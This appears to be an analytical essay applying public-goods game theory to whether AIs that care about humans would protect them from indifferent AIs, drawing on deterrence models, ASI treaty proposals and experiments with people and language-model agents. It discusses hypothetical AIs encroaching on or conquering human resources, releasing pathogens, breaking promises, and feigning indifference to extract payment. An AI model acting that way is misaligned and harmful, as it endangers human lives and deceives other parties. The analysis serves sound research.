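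In cyber security, AI helps attackers and defenders with much the same work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, makes large-scale deception easier, and shortens attacks, which strains defences run by humans. It also says that hostile states coordinate and share tools, while defenders often work in isolation. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that defenders can also use the abilities that help attackers, such as understanding code and searching tirelessly in parallel. It warns that prices, infrastructure or another state's export rules could cut a country's defenders off from the models its enemies use.

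Both could be right, since one is largely about how defenders work now and the other is about what they could do. A caring AI would not react at human speed, so we can learn little about it from the strain on human-run defences. But isolation would still be a problem if caring AIs didn't share what they found.

In biology, the evidence is more limited and the defences are harder to deliver. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Controlled studies suggest that AI helps substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies have yet to confirm this. Many of the safeguards have had little thorough testing, and users can remove them from models whose weights are public. The report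 also says it is unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The same report lists defences that don't depend on controlling AI models. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new diseases, cutting the spread of pathogens indoors and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. According to the report, these measures can probably reduce biological risks at least partly.

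A caring AI can copy a software repair to every machine almost immediately, but it has to manufacture a vaccine and get it to each person. Software also has a finite number of flaws at any moment, while an attacker may be able to design a new pathogen to evade each vaccine. Clean indoor air and broad antivirals look more promising than separate vaccines because they block many pathogens at once, which is the closest biological equivalent to repairing every software flaw.

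### Protection by threat

A guardian may not have to win a battle if it can make encroaching unprofitable. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, powerful AIs almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or a loss of trade. Suppose that an uncaring AI would gain W by a successful encroachment and lose Z if it failed, and let p be its chance of success. It holds back if

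p < Z / (Z + W)

The threat works very well against careless industry. An AI that could gain a billionth of its resources by ignoring humans, but would lose a thousandth if it failed, would have to be about 99.9999% sure of success to go ahead. The threat is much weaker against conquest. An AI that held a tenth of all resources could gain the other nine tenths and lose only its own, so it would attack if it had more than a 10% chance of winning. Humans might then die in the war, even though it was not about them.

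The guardian must also be willing to carry out its threat, which is doubtful if it cares only slightly about humans. Once humans are dead, a caring AI that punishes their killer suffers the losses of a fight without saving anyone. It could make its threat more credible by responding to early signs of encroachment, while there are still people to save, or by building a reputation for following through that matters to it for other reasons.

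Governments face a version of the same problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage will deter such attempts. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument into three claims about China deterring the United States. China must expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers 70% likely. It must then act in ways that delay US development by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down (60%). Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

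One objection is that there may be no clear line to defend. A state could add computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter, and that a state can show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage and escalating. The objection seems stronger for gradual threats to humans than for sudden ones. Waste heat from an uncaring AI's factories rises slowly, so a guardian would have to choose a limit and announce it. Releasing a virus is a clear violation, but a response may come too late and the culprit may be hard to identify.

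Another objection is that the target could move its data centres underground or spread them out. Delaney answers that AI chips are concentrated and vulnerable for now, and that hardening them would take time and money. An AI with factories across the solar system would be a harder target.

Threats can also cause the wars they are meant to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This is appealing for states that all want to survive and fear an accident. Assurance would do less to restrain an AI that wanted only to grow, but resilience, in this case refuges, would help regardless of what the other AIs wanted.

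How heavily states must arm to deter an attack depends on the balance between attack and defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy arming and any wars are large. A large advantage for attackers makes war likely but quicker and less destructive. Humans who depend on one of the two sides may not benefit from a shorter war, because they could die if that side is quickly defeated.

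### Turning a weakest link into a threshold

In an enforced agreement, the members back a shared rule with a joint threat. The most detailed proposal concerns governments and companies, and aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Members would track AI chips and keep all but small groups of them in monitored facilities. They would sanction states that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt those states' development of superintelligence.

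Without enforcement, this kind of restraint is a weakest-link good. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. With enforcement, restraint becomes a threshold good for the coalition's members. Not everyone has to be willing, as long as the coalition has enough power to detect and stop violators.

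The same could be true of AIs. Suppose that seven of ten AIs don't care about humans, but the three that do hold 60% of all military power and can combine it. These three could ban the others from building on Earth and enforce the ban. If they held only 20%, they would need allies among the uncaring AIs, which might join in return for resources or because they also wanted to prevent a war. The number of caring AIs would matter less than their combined strength and what they could offer potential allies.

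Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist, that advances in AI could make it less effective, and that it creates some risk of authoritarian rule. Agreements among AIs could fail for other reasons. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight when they have reason to hide their strength or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Concessions from a weaker AI may make a stronger one even stronger and better able to attack later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large gains from trade could give the stronger AI a reason to keep its word.

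Inspection would help reveal hidden strength, but only a lasting balance of power would make promises credible. A coalition with 60% of all power would lose its majority in about eight years if it grew by 90% a year while its rivals doubled every year. Caring AIs that wanted to rely on enforcement would therefore have to limit their rivals' growth while they were still stronger.

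## Predicting how much each AI would contribute

Three caring AIs may together be strong enough to protect humans and still fail to do it, because each would rather leave the work to the other two. The rules for combining contributions determine what result a given list of contributions produces, but not how much each AI would choose to give. Economists usually predict such choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own.

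Suppose that each of ten AIs has the payoff

2w√G − g

where G is the amount of the good, g is the AI's own contribution and w measures how much it cares whether humans live. The formula is invented, and its main virtue is that the answers come out as simple numbers. A little more of the good is worth w/√G per unit to an AI, so the benefit of another unit shrinks as G grows. A unit of contribution always costs 1.

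### Ten AIs that care equally

Let w be 1 for all ten AIs. Under summation, a unit from any AI adds a unit to the total, so an AI gains by giving more as long as 1/√G is greater than 1. The AIs therefore stop giving at G = 1. If they split this equally, each gives 0.1 and has a payoff of 1.9.

The ten AIs would do much better if they gave 100 in total. Each unit benefits all ten, so their combined gain from one more unit is 10/√G, which is greater than the unit given until G reaches 100. Each AI would then give 10 and have a payoff of 20 − 10 = 10. But this isn't an equilibrium, because at a total of 100 an AI gets back only a tenth of each unit it gives. Varian showed that adding identical contributors raises the best total but leaves the equilibrium total unchanged. A hundred of these AIs would still give 1 in total, although the best total would be 10,000.

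Under the best-shot rule, an AI that expects nothing from the others gives 1 and has a payoff of 2 − 1 = 1. The other nine each get 2 without giving anything. One of them could improve the result only by giving more than 1 itself, which would lower its payoff from 2 to below 1, so all nine give nothing. There are ten such equilibria, one for each possible giver. The best amount for the group is again 100, this time from a single AI.

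The giver need not be the AI that cares most. Varian says it always is, but Cornes and Hartley show that when several contributors are each willing to provide the good alone, any of them can end up doing so. In this example, an AI can be the only giver if its w is at least half that of each other AI. Suppose A has a w of 1.5 and B has a w of 1. A would give 2.25 if B gave nothing. But if B is already giving 1, A gets a payoff of 3 by giving nothing, compared with 2.25 from providing the good itself. Humans then get 1 instead of 2.25.

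Under the weakest-link rule, an AI gains nothing by contributing more than the lowest contribution among the others. It gains by matching that contribution up to the point where 1/√G = 1, or G = 1, so every common level from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. Raising the common level by one unit takes 10 units of contributions and gives the ten AIs a combined benefit of 10/√G, so the best level is 1. No AI free-rides, but they can still get stuck at a lower level because each expects the others to stay there.

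Brooks retells a two-player version in which each player gives up 1 to contribute and gets 2 if both contribute. A player should contribute if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If there were ten players and all had to contribute, each would need at least a 50% chance that the other nine all would, which means each of the nine must be about 93% likely to contribute if their choices are independent.

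Intelligent AIs may not settle on the best level, even though all of them prefer it. Cornes and Hartley let their formula for weaker-link goods approach the exact minimum. In the limit there is one equilibrium, and it is usually worse than the best one. In this example it is 1/n², or 0.01 for ten AIs. With an exact minimum, an AI that gives a unit less lowers the result by a full unit. With even a slightly smoother rule, if all ten give the same amount, one AI's cut lowers the result by only about a tenth as much, so each is tempted to give less. The efficient outcome may therefore depend on the weakest-link rule holding exactly, which it seldom does.

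### When wealth affects giving

An AI's wealth makes no difference in the formula above. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, studied summation goods in a more general model where wealth matters. They found that there is a unique equilibrium under very weak assumptions, and that moving a little wealth from one contributor to another doesn't change the total contributed.

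To see why, suppose that an AI's payoff is the amount it keeps multiplied by G. It then gives until what it keeps equals G. Two caring AIs with 6 units each keep 4 and give 2, so G is 4. If one unit moves from one AI to the other, the richer AI gives 3 and the poorer gives 1, so G is still 4. If three units move instead, the AIs have 9 and 3. The poorer one stops giving, the richer one gives half of its 9 units, and G rises to 4.5. G would be 6 if one caring AI owned all 12 units, and about 1.1 if ten shared them equally.

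Equality among caring AIs can therefore be bad for humans. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the 1986 paper's surprises that equalising incomes may reduce how much of a public good people voluntarily provide. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews later work, including Andreoni's proof that in a large group only the richest member gives.

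They also point out that when one member does all the giving, the others may all be better off if each gives it some of their wealth. Suppose that one caring AI has 9 units and nine others have 3 each. Only the first gives, and G is 4.5. If each of the nine hands over half a unit, the first AI has 13.5 and G rises to 6.75. The nine keep less, but each one's payoff rises from 13.5 to about 16.9. They would need an agreement, because an AI that handed over half a unit alone would be worse off.

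A best-shot provider may also want to pay someone else to take over. In Cornes and Hartley's example, two players have 8 units each. If the first gives 4 to the public good, its payoff is 16 and the second player's is 32. If the first instead transfers 4 units to the second, the second has 12 and gives 6, and the payoffs rise to 24 and 36. Caring AIs with similar wealth might therefore do better to fund one guardian than to wait for one another to act.

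### One AI that doesn't care

If w is 0 for one of the ten AIs in the first formula, that AI gives nothing under any rule, because giving uses up some of its resources and brings it no benefit.

| Rule | Equilibrium if all ten care | Equilibrium if nine care | Best amount if all ten care | Best amount if nine care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 1 | 1 | 100 | 81 |
| Best shot | 1 | 1 | 100 | 81 |
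| Weakest link | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

Under summation and best shot, the equilibrium stays the same because the remaining nine already have reason to provide 1 unit. Under the weakest-link rule, it falls to 0. The other nine stop giving too, since their contributions would be wasted.

The tenth AI contributes nothing because it is indifferent to human survival, not because it is free-riding. A free-rider under summation wants the total to rise to 100 and would sign a binding agreement for every AI to give 10, because its own payoff would rise from 1.9 to 10. The tenth AI would lose 10 by signing. Better communication, more trust and stronger promises among the nine caring AIs could solve a free-riding problem, but they would leave the tenth AI's contribution at zero. The nine have to pay it, replace its contribution or restrain it by force.

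The best level with nine caring AIs is lower than 1 because the nine have to cover the tenth's share. Raising the common level to g takes a total contribution of 10g and is worth 18√g to the nine, so they do best at g = 0.81. Each would contribute 0.9, including its part of the tenth AI's share, and have a payoff of 0.9, compared with 1 if the tenth AI had cared. One indifferent AI therefore causes either total failure or a loss of only a tenth, depending on whether the others can make up for it.

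### Paying and replacing the weakest link

Economists have studied this problem in foreign aid, because poor disease control in one country can endanger every other. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared gifts of money with gifts in kind, such as sending doctors. In their model, two countries first choose cash transfers and then contribute to the good in either country. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, report the main result that cash can leave both countries better off than gifts in kind if they are equally efficient at producing the good.

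Lei and colleagues solve a related model in which gifts in kind also come first. Suppose that a rich country has 10 units, a poor one has 2, and each country's payoff is again what it keeps multiplied by G. Without aid, the poor country gives 1, so the rich country also gives 1. The rich country does best to send 2 units of cash. The poor country then has 4 and gives 2, the rich country matches it, and G doubles:

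| | G | Rich country's payoff | Poor country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Cash | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Aid in kind | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

The donor gains even though it cares only about its own payoff. Aid in kind does better than cash here because the countries are so unequal. With a smaller gap, cash and aid in kind would give the same result, and if the countries were nearly equal, the richer one would send nothing.

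But cash works only because the poor country already wants the good. In Lei and colleagues' model, each country contributes at most a fixed fraction of its wealth, which depends on how much it values the good. If that fraction is zero, no gift of cash, however large, will make the country contribute. An unconditional gift to an uncaring AI would likewise not help humans. The payment would have to depend on what the AI did, as with a yearly fee for keeping its factories off Earth.

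Aid in kind doesn't have this weakness, because the donor makes the missing contribution itself. It suits provision much better than restraint, since a caring AI can grow food in another's place but can't substitute its own restraint for another's. It might still be able to repair some of the damage the other AI causes.

Caparrós and Finus (2016) note in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* that gifts in kind basically turn a weakest-link good into a summation good. Free-riding then returns, because all nine caring AIs benefit when any of them contributes in place of the tenth. If one AI does this alone, it must contribute 2 units to raise the level by 1, one for itself and one for the tenth. It stops raising the level at G = 0.25, where its marginal benefit, 1/√G, equals 2. The other eight match that level and have payoffs of 0.75, while the AI that also contributes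 for the tenth has 0.5.

Caparrós and Finus call an agreement stable if no member would do better by leaving, given that the remaining members then choose again what is best for themselves. An agreement between two AIs to share the replacement cost is not stable. Together they would choose a level of about 0.44, and each would have a payoff of 0.67. If one left, the other would provide a level of 0.25 alone, and the one that left would have a payoff of 0.75. Larger agreements, up to all nine AIs, are unstable for the same reason. Without a way to hold members to the agreement, the nine would get a level of 0.25 instead of 0.81.

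Caparrós and Finus are more optimistic in general. They find that differences between the parties can help cooperation if the parties can compensate one another, and that even an agreement among everyone can be stable. Such an agreement is stable here even in the opposite case, where one AI cares and nine don't, because the level would fall to zero if any party left. But the caring AI has to compensate the other nine for their contributions as well as make its own, so it chooses a level of only 0.01. With three caring AIs out of ten and a binding agreement, the level would be 0.09. Compensation can therefore sustain a weakest-link good with little burden on the caring AIs when only one AI is indifferent, but it raises the level very little when most are.

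### When any one AI could act

Some tasks, such as closing a valve or sending out a vaccine design, need only one AI to make a fixed effort. Every caring AI wants the task done but would prefer that another AI do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced this situation as a model of "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to one another.

Suppose n AIs each gain b if at least one of them acts, and each AI that acts loses c, which is less than b. In one kind of equilibrium, a single AI acts and the rest rely on it. But if nothing distinguishes the AIs and they can't communicate, they have no way to choose which one acts. The natural prediction is then the symmetric equilibrium, in which each AI fails to act with the same probability q.

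An AI that acts gets b − c for certain. One that doesn't act gets b unless all n − 1 others also fail to act, so its expected payoff is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Each AI is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which means that

qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Cost as a share of benefit (c/b) | One AI | Two AIs | Ten AIs | Limit for very many AIs |
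|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.9 |

Adding more caring AIs makes failure more likely, though the probability never rises above c/b. Failure is therefore unlikely when the task requires little from each AI compared with how much it cares about the outcome. If c/b is 0.01, for example, each of ten AIs acts only 40% of the time, but at least one of them almost always acts.

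The ratio c/b can be high even when saving humans takes a tiny share of an AI's resources. If it took the billionth that Greenblatt estimated, and an AI would give up at most 1.1 billionths, c/b would be about 0.9. That AI would certainly save humans if it were alone, but in a group of ten like it, there is an 89% chance that none would.

The problem may remain even if only one of several volunteers has to do the work. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance of nobody acting still rises with group size in this case. The effect of group size is less certain when more effort brings a higher chance of success. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) analyses such a case and finds that adding players can either raise or lower the overall chance.

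AIs that can communicate could avoid this with a simple convention, such as having the AI with the lowest serial number act. If they can see one another but have no convention, they may wait. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyses volunteers who decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will act.

The delay is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose that each AI loses d for every day that humans stay in danger, and that on any day each has the same small chance λ of acting. Waiting a day costs an AI d, but it saves c if one of the others acts first, which has a probability of about (n − 1)λ. In equilibrium these balance, so λ = d/((n − 1)c). Since all n AIs might act, the average wait is about

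1/(nλ) = ((n − 1)/n) × (c/d)

If acting is as bad for an AI as 100 days of danger, two AIs wait about 50 days on average and ten wait about 90. A caring AI on its own would act at once. A wait of 90 days may not matter for a slow build-up of heat, but it would be far too long in an epidemic.

### Thresholds and the contribution that makes the difference

A threshold can make AIs give much more than they would under plain summation. Suppose the first formula still applies, with w equal to 1 for all ten AIs, but the good exists only if total contributions reach T. Each AI then gets a benefit of 2√T if the total reaches T and nothing otherwise.

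Let T be 25, so that the benefit to each AI is 10. If each of the ten AIs gives 2.5, every contribution is pivotal, meaning that the good would not exist without it. An AI that stopped contributing would save 2.5 but lose 10, so none of them would stop. Under summation, the same AIs gave a total of 1.

But there is also an equilibrium in which no AI contributes. If the others gave nothing, an AI would have to contribute 25 for a benefit of 10, and a smaller contribution would achieve nothing. One AI will contribute the whole threshold T only if T is no more than its benefit of 2√T, so T can be at most 4. A group of m caring AIs can meet a threshold of up to 4m², or 36 for three AIs and 400 for ten, without any of them contributing more than the good is worth to it. For thresholds between 4 and the group's limit, the same AIs with the same motives might save humans or do nothing.

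An indifferent AI does much less damage here than under the weakest-link rule. If one of the ten doesn't care, the highest threshold the group can cover falls from 400 to 324. The indifferent AI would have a veto only if the threshold required all ten to take part.

When the threshold counts contributors, being pivotal can be a matter of luck. In *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013), as in Palfrey and Rosenthal's version without refunds, volunteers pay their costs even if too few come forward. If ten AIs need four volunteers, one AI's effort matters only when exactly three of the other nine also volunteer. If each volunteers independently with probability p, the chance of this is

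84 × p³ × (1 − p)⁶

The chance that an AI's effort is pivotal is highest when p is one third, and even then it is only 27%, so an AI whose cost is more than 27% of its benefit would not volunteer in such a group. But if the AIs could name four volunteers in advance, each would know that its effort was pivotal and would contribute at any cost below the benefit.

Uncertainty about the threshold can have a similar effect. Suppose the good is still worth 10 to each AI, but T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50, so its average is still 25. Contributing an extra unit now raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to an AI that gives up 1 to do it, so no AI contributes. AIs that might save humans if they knew exactly how much food or clean air humans needed might therefore not save them if they were less well informed, even if they cared just as much.

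Someone could pay to learn the threshold, but that knowledge would itself be a public good if shared. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models groups in which some members buy information about the threshold and others use it without paying. The model also includes members who buy and share the information but never contribute toward reaching the threshold.

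### If the AIs don't know one another's motives

The calculations so far assume that every AI knows how much the others care. Suppose a caring AI thinks each of the others has some chance of being indifferent, and let r be the chance that all the others care. Under the weakest-link rule, its expected payoff from giving g, if the other caring AIs give at least as much, is 2r√g − g. This is highest at g = r², so r² is the best level that caring AIs can sustain. With ten AIs and a 1% chance that each of the others is indifferent, the level falls from 1 to 0.83. With a 10% chance, it falls to 0.15, even if all ten do care.

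Doubt has the opposite effect in the volunteer's dilemma. When c/b is 0.01 and there are ten AIs, each acts with a probability of about 40% in equilibrium. If only half of the AIs are likely to care, the caring ones make up for the rest by acting 80% of the time. Doubt could therefore help humans when they need only one rescuer, but hurt them when they need every AI to hold back.

*On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) studies contributors who don't know one another's costs. It finds that everyone benefits if even one contributor's costs are likely to be lower. A caring AI would therefore gain by proving that it cares, for instance by opening itself to inspection. But if it expects indifferent AIs to be paid for contributing, it has good reason to pretend not to care. If all ten AIs care and say so, each can have a payoff of 1. If one convinces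 the other nine that it is indifferent, they will cover its contribution at a level of 0.81, and its payoff will be 1.8.

### If some AIs move first

The AIs may also act in turn. Varian finds that this never increases the total under summation and may reduce it, because an AI that moves first can give nothing and rely on one that cares less. Suppose A has a w of 1.2 and B has a w of 1. If they choose at the same time, A gives 1.44. If A moves first, it can give nothing and rely on B to give 1, which raises A's payoff from 1.44 to 2.4. When moving first, A would contribute only if its w were more than twice B's.

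Under the weakest-link rule, moving in turn helps because the first AI can give 1 and expect the rest to match it, so the group reaches the best level. A visible early commitment to stay off Earth might therefore be very useful among AIs that all care at least a little. It would not change what an AI with a w of 0 does, since that AI has no reason to match anyone.

### If an AI cares about its own part

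The formulas also assume that an AI cares whether humans live but not who saves them. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) argues that the same kind of assumption about people has untenable implications, and that economists should reconsider why people give.

Suppose an AI gets satisfaction v from each unit it gives, in addition to the benefit of the good. Its net cost per unit is then 1 − v, and under summation the ten AIs give until 1/√G = 1 − v. If v is 0.5, the total rises from 1 to 4. If v is 0.9, it rises to 100, which the AIs could previously reach only with an agreement. The volunteer's dilemma disappears if the satisfaction of acting exceeds the cost.

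This kind of motive could matter most for restraint. An AI might have a firm rule against destroying what humans need while giving no weight to human survival. It would follow that rule whatever the other AIs did, so it would not be the weak link that the formula predicts when w = 0. But it would have no reason to build a shelter or stop another AI from attacking one.

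## Checking the predictions against experiments with people and AI agents

For decades, economists have used games to test how people pay for public goods, and researchers have recently started running the same games with language models. In almost all of these games, the experimenter pays every player more if the group succeeds, so each player is in the position of a caring AI. If a group fails under these conditions, caring AIs could fail in the same way. A group's success is weaker evidence that caring AIs would succeed, because the games rarely include a player who is indifferent to the good and almost never include an attacker.

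### Giving under three rules

In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, players who moved in turn free-rode least under weakest link and most under best shot, which strongly confirmed the predicted pattern. Players who moved at the same time made only partial progress toward the theoretically recommended outcome.

Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, note that those experiments used only two players. They ran a larger test with 272 economics students in teams of four. Each student kept whatever they didn't contribute and also received twice the team's output, which was the average, smallest or largest contribution. The average is the summation rule divided by four. The teams played ten rounds, then ten more that they hadn't expected.

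In some versions, the lowest contributor received nothing from the team's output unless everyone had given the same amount. That player's share was either lost or went to the others. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of their money that students contributed, and the second is the team's output as a share of the maximum:

| Output depends on | No exclusion | Exclusion, share lost | Exclusion, share goes to the others |
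|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31%, 31% | 88%, 88% | 97%, 97% |
| Smallest contribution | 22%, 13% | 44%, 26% | 77%, 61% |
| Largest contribution | 35%, 79% | 99%, 100% | 94%, 100% |

Without exclusion, students gave least under the weakest-link rule, where theory predicts the least free-riding. Low giving is compatible with little free-riding, because wary people can all give little under this rule without anyone free-riding. Four people choosing at once have more reason to be wary than two who take turns.

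The rule for combining contributions affected the outcome far more than generosity did. Students gave only about one and a half times as much under best shot as under weakest link, but produced six times as much of the public good. Similar willingness to help among AIs could therefore lead to very different results for humans, depending on whether humans need one AI to provide a refuge or every AI to show restraint.

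Exclusion nearly solved the problem under the other two rules. Under the weakest-link rule, it had little effect when the excluded share was lost, because the excluded player's contribution still determined the output. It worked much better when the share went to the other players, who then had more to gain by contributing. If caring AIs expelled an AI from a coalition, that AI could still determine the outcome by ruining the air. The caring AIs also couldn't take away its share of human survival, which is non-excludable, so they would have to withhold something else, such as trade.

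### Large groups and the lowest effort

The best-known evidence on weakest-link goods comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and then learned the group's smallest choice. Each student's pay for a round was

$0.60 + $0.20 × (smallest effort) − $0.10 × (own effort)

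Each student earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that students' choices varied widely at first, but 72% had fallen to 1 by the tenth round. The experimenters then made effort free for some groups, and 96% of students reached 7 within five rounds. When effort became costly again, 84% reached 1 within another five rounds, so their recent success together hadn't given them enough confidence to continue.

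Group size matters because choosing 7 instead of 1 pays only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half, which is the cost of a unit of effort (0.10) divided by its benefit (0.20). With 14 others choosing independently, each must be about 95% likely to choose 7, while a single partner need only be 50% likely. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that pairs of students who stayed together reached the best outcome, but pairs that changed every round did not.

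If effort had cost one cent instead of ten, each of the 14 others would have needed to be only about 81% likely to choose 7. Caring AIs should therefore tolerate more doubt about whether others will show restraint when their own restraint requires very little of them, measured against how much they value human survival rather than against their total resources.

Several other experimenters have found the same collapse, in groups as small as six. Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude from their survey that such failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when the best outcome pays more, effort costs less, and they have more rounds or can raise their effort in smaller steps. In a related two-player game, letting both players send messages eliminated the failures.

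Powerful AIs could probably arrange many of these conditions for themselves. They could talk to one another, and each could limit its industry in small steps while watching whether the others followed. This would help AIs that doubt one another, but it would not motivate one that is indifferent to human survival.

Language models do better at this game than students. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models with openly available weights in groups of ten. Each player chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's smallest effort minus its own. The models came close to the best group outcome 64% of the time, compared with 2.4% in a game where contributions were summed. People in similar weakest-link games usually fall to an effort of about 3 or 4.

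This may be partly because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that knew they were playing with copies of themselves but couldn't communicate. They did better than the equilibrium benchmark in most types of two-player game, especially when success required matching choices. But in team games with three actions, most models did worse than the benchmark. AIs from competing developers would have less in common than these copies, so they should find it even harder to guess what the others will do.

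Even willing agents can fail by accident when everyone must succeed. In one experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a group of ten agents succeeded only if all of them took the right final action. Each agent did so 96% of the time. If their failures were independent, the group would succeed with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. The observed rate was 69%. To reach 99%, each agent would have had to be right about 99.9% of the time. The close match suggests that failures were nearly independent in this task, but it doesn't show that the motives of copies of an AI would be equally independent.

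### Known and unknown thresholds

Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed a threshold game to study how groups might prevent dangerous climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose their savings with a known probability.

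*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the groups reached the target when this probability was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. At 10%, giving nothing made sense because it left a player with 36 units on average, compared with 20 for paying an equal share of the target. At 90%, giving nothing left a player with only 4 units on average, yet half of the groups still failed. Caring AIs could likewise miss a threshold that each had good reason to help meet.

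Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) made the threshold uncertain. Their groups had ten players with 20 tokens each. When players knew they needed 150 tokens in total, 80% of groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average chance of success was 7%. The theory predicts this for uncertain thresholds. In a follow-up experiment, players facing an uncertain threshold gave only about half of what they had pledged.

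A later experiment in Vienna reached a different result for goods that depend on total contributions. The average chance of success was 60% with a known threshold and 50% with an uncertain one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These students mostly kept their pledges, which may explain why the result differed. However, when each of the ten players had to reach the threshold separately, uncertainty cut the success rate from 90% to 15%, even though average contributions hardly changed. About 5% of players gave nothing, and at that rate about 40% of randomly formed groups of ten will include at least one such player.

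Reliable promises might therefore be enough to provide a summation good when nobody knows exactly how much humans need, but restraint would require reliable promises from every AI.

Huynh and colleagues ran Milinski's game with groups of six copies of the same language model. Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share of the target, about 20 units, at every risk above zero. Unlike people, they gave about the same amount at a 10% risk as at a 90% risk. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 always reached the target, though the Grok copies gave nearly everything they had. Qwen3-235B reached it in only 2% of games, because almost every copy gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last.

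Mixed groups show how a threshold good can become something like a weakest-link good. Five copies of Gemini with one copy of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Six equal shares add up to exactly the target of 120, so one missing contribution was enough to make the group fail. The theory favours such exact plans, in which every contribution is pivotal, but they leave no reserve if one AI drops out.

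Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok, which gave more than equal shares, usually coped with the same dropout. But extra giving can also lead others to give less. When GPT-5.6 Luna played with five generous copies of Grok, it gave only 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. Caring AIs would need to keep a reserve without encouraging one another to rely on it.

### Who acts when anyone could

In the volunteer's dilemma, where one helper is enough, theory predicts that larger groups fail more often. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* cites experiments by Goeree and colleagues (2017) and Campos-Mercade (2021), and reports that each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, as predicted. But experiments typically find no evidence that larger groups fail more often. Having more caring AIs may therefore be less dangerous than the theory suggests, if they resemble people in this respect.

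AI agents don't always do what they say they will. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models announced their plans and then played a volunteer's dilemma. They broke their promises 35–41% of the time, with no trend as groups grew from three agents to ten. Some broken promises can benefit everyone, so this isn't the rate at which groups failed. The result does suggest that if AIs agreed on which one of them should act, they couldn't assume that it would.

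*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with more realistic work. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of computing jobs, and all the agents shared a budget too small to run every job. When the agents could exchange messages, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 12%. A single agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5.

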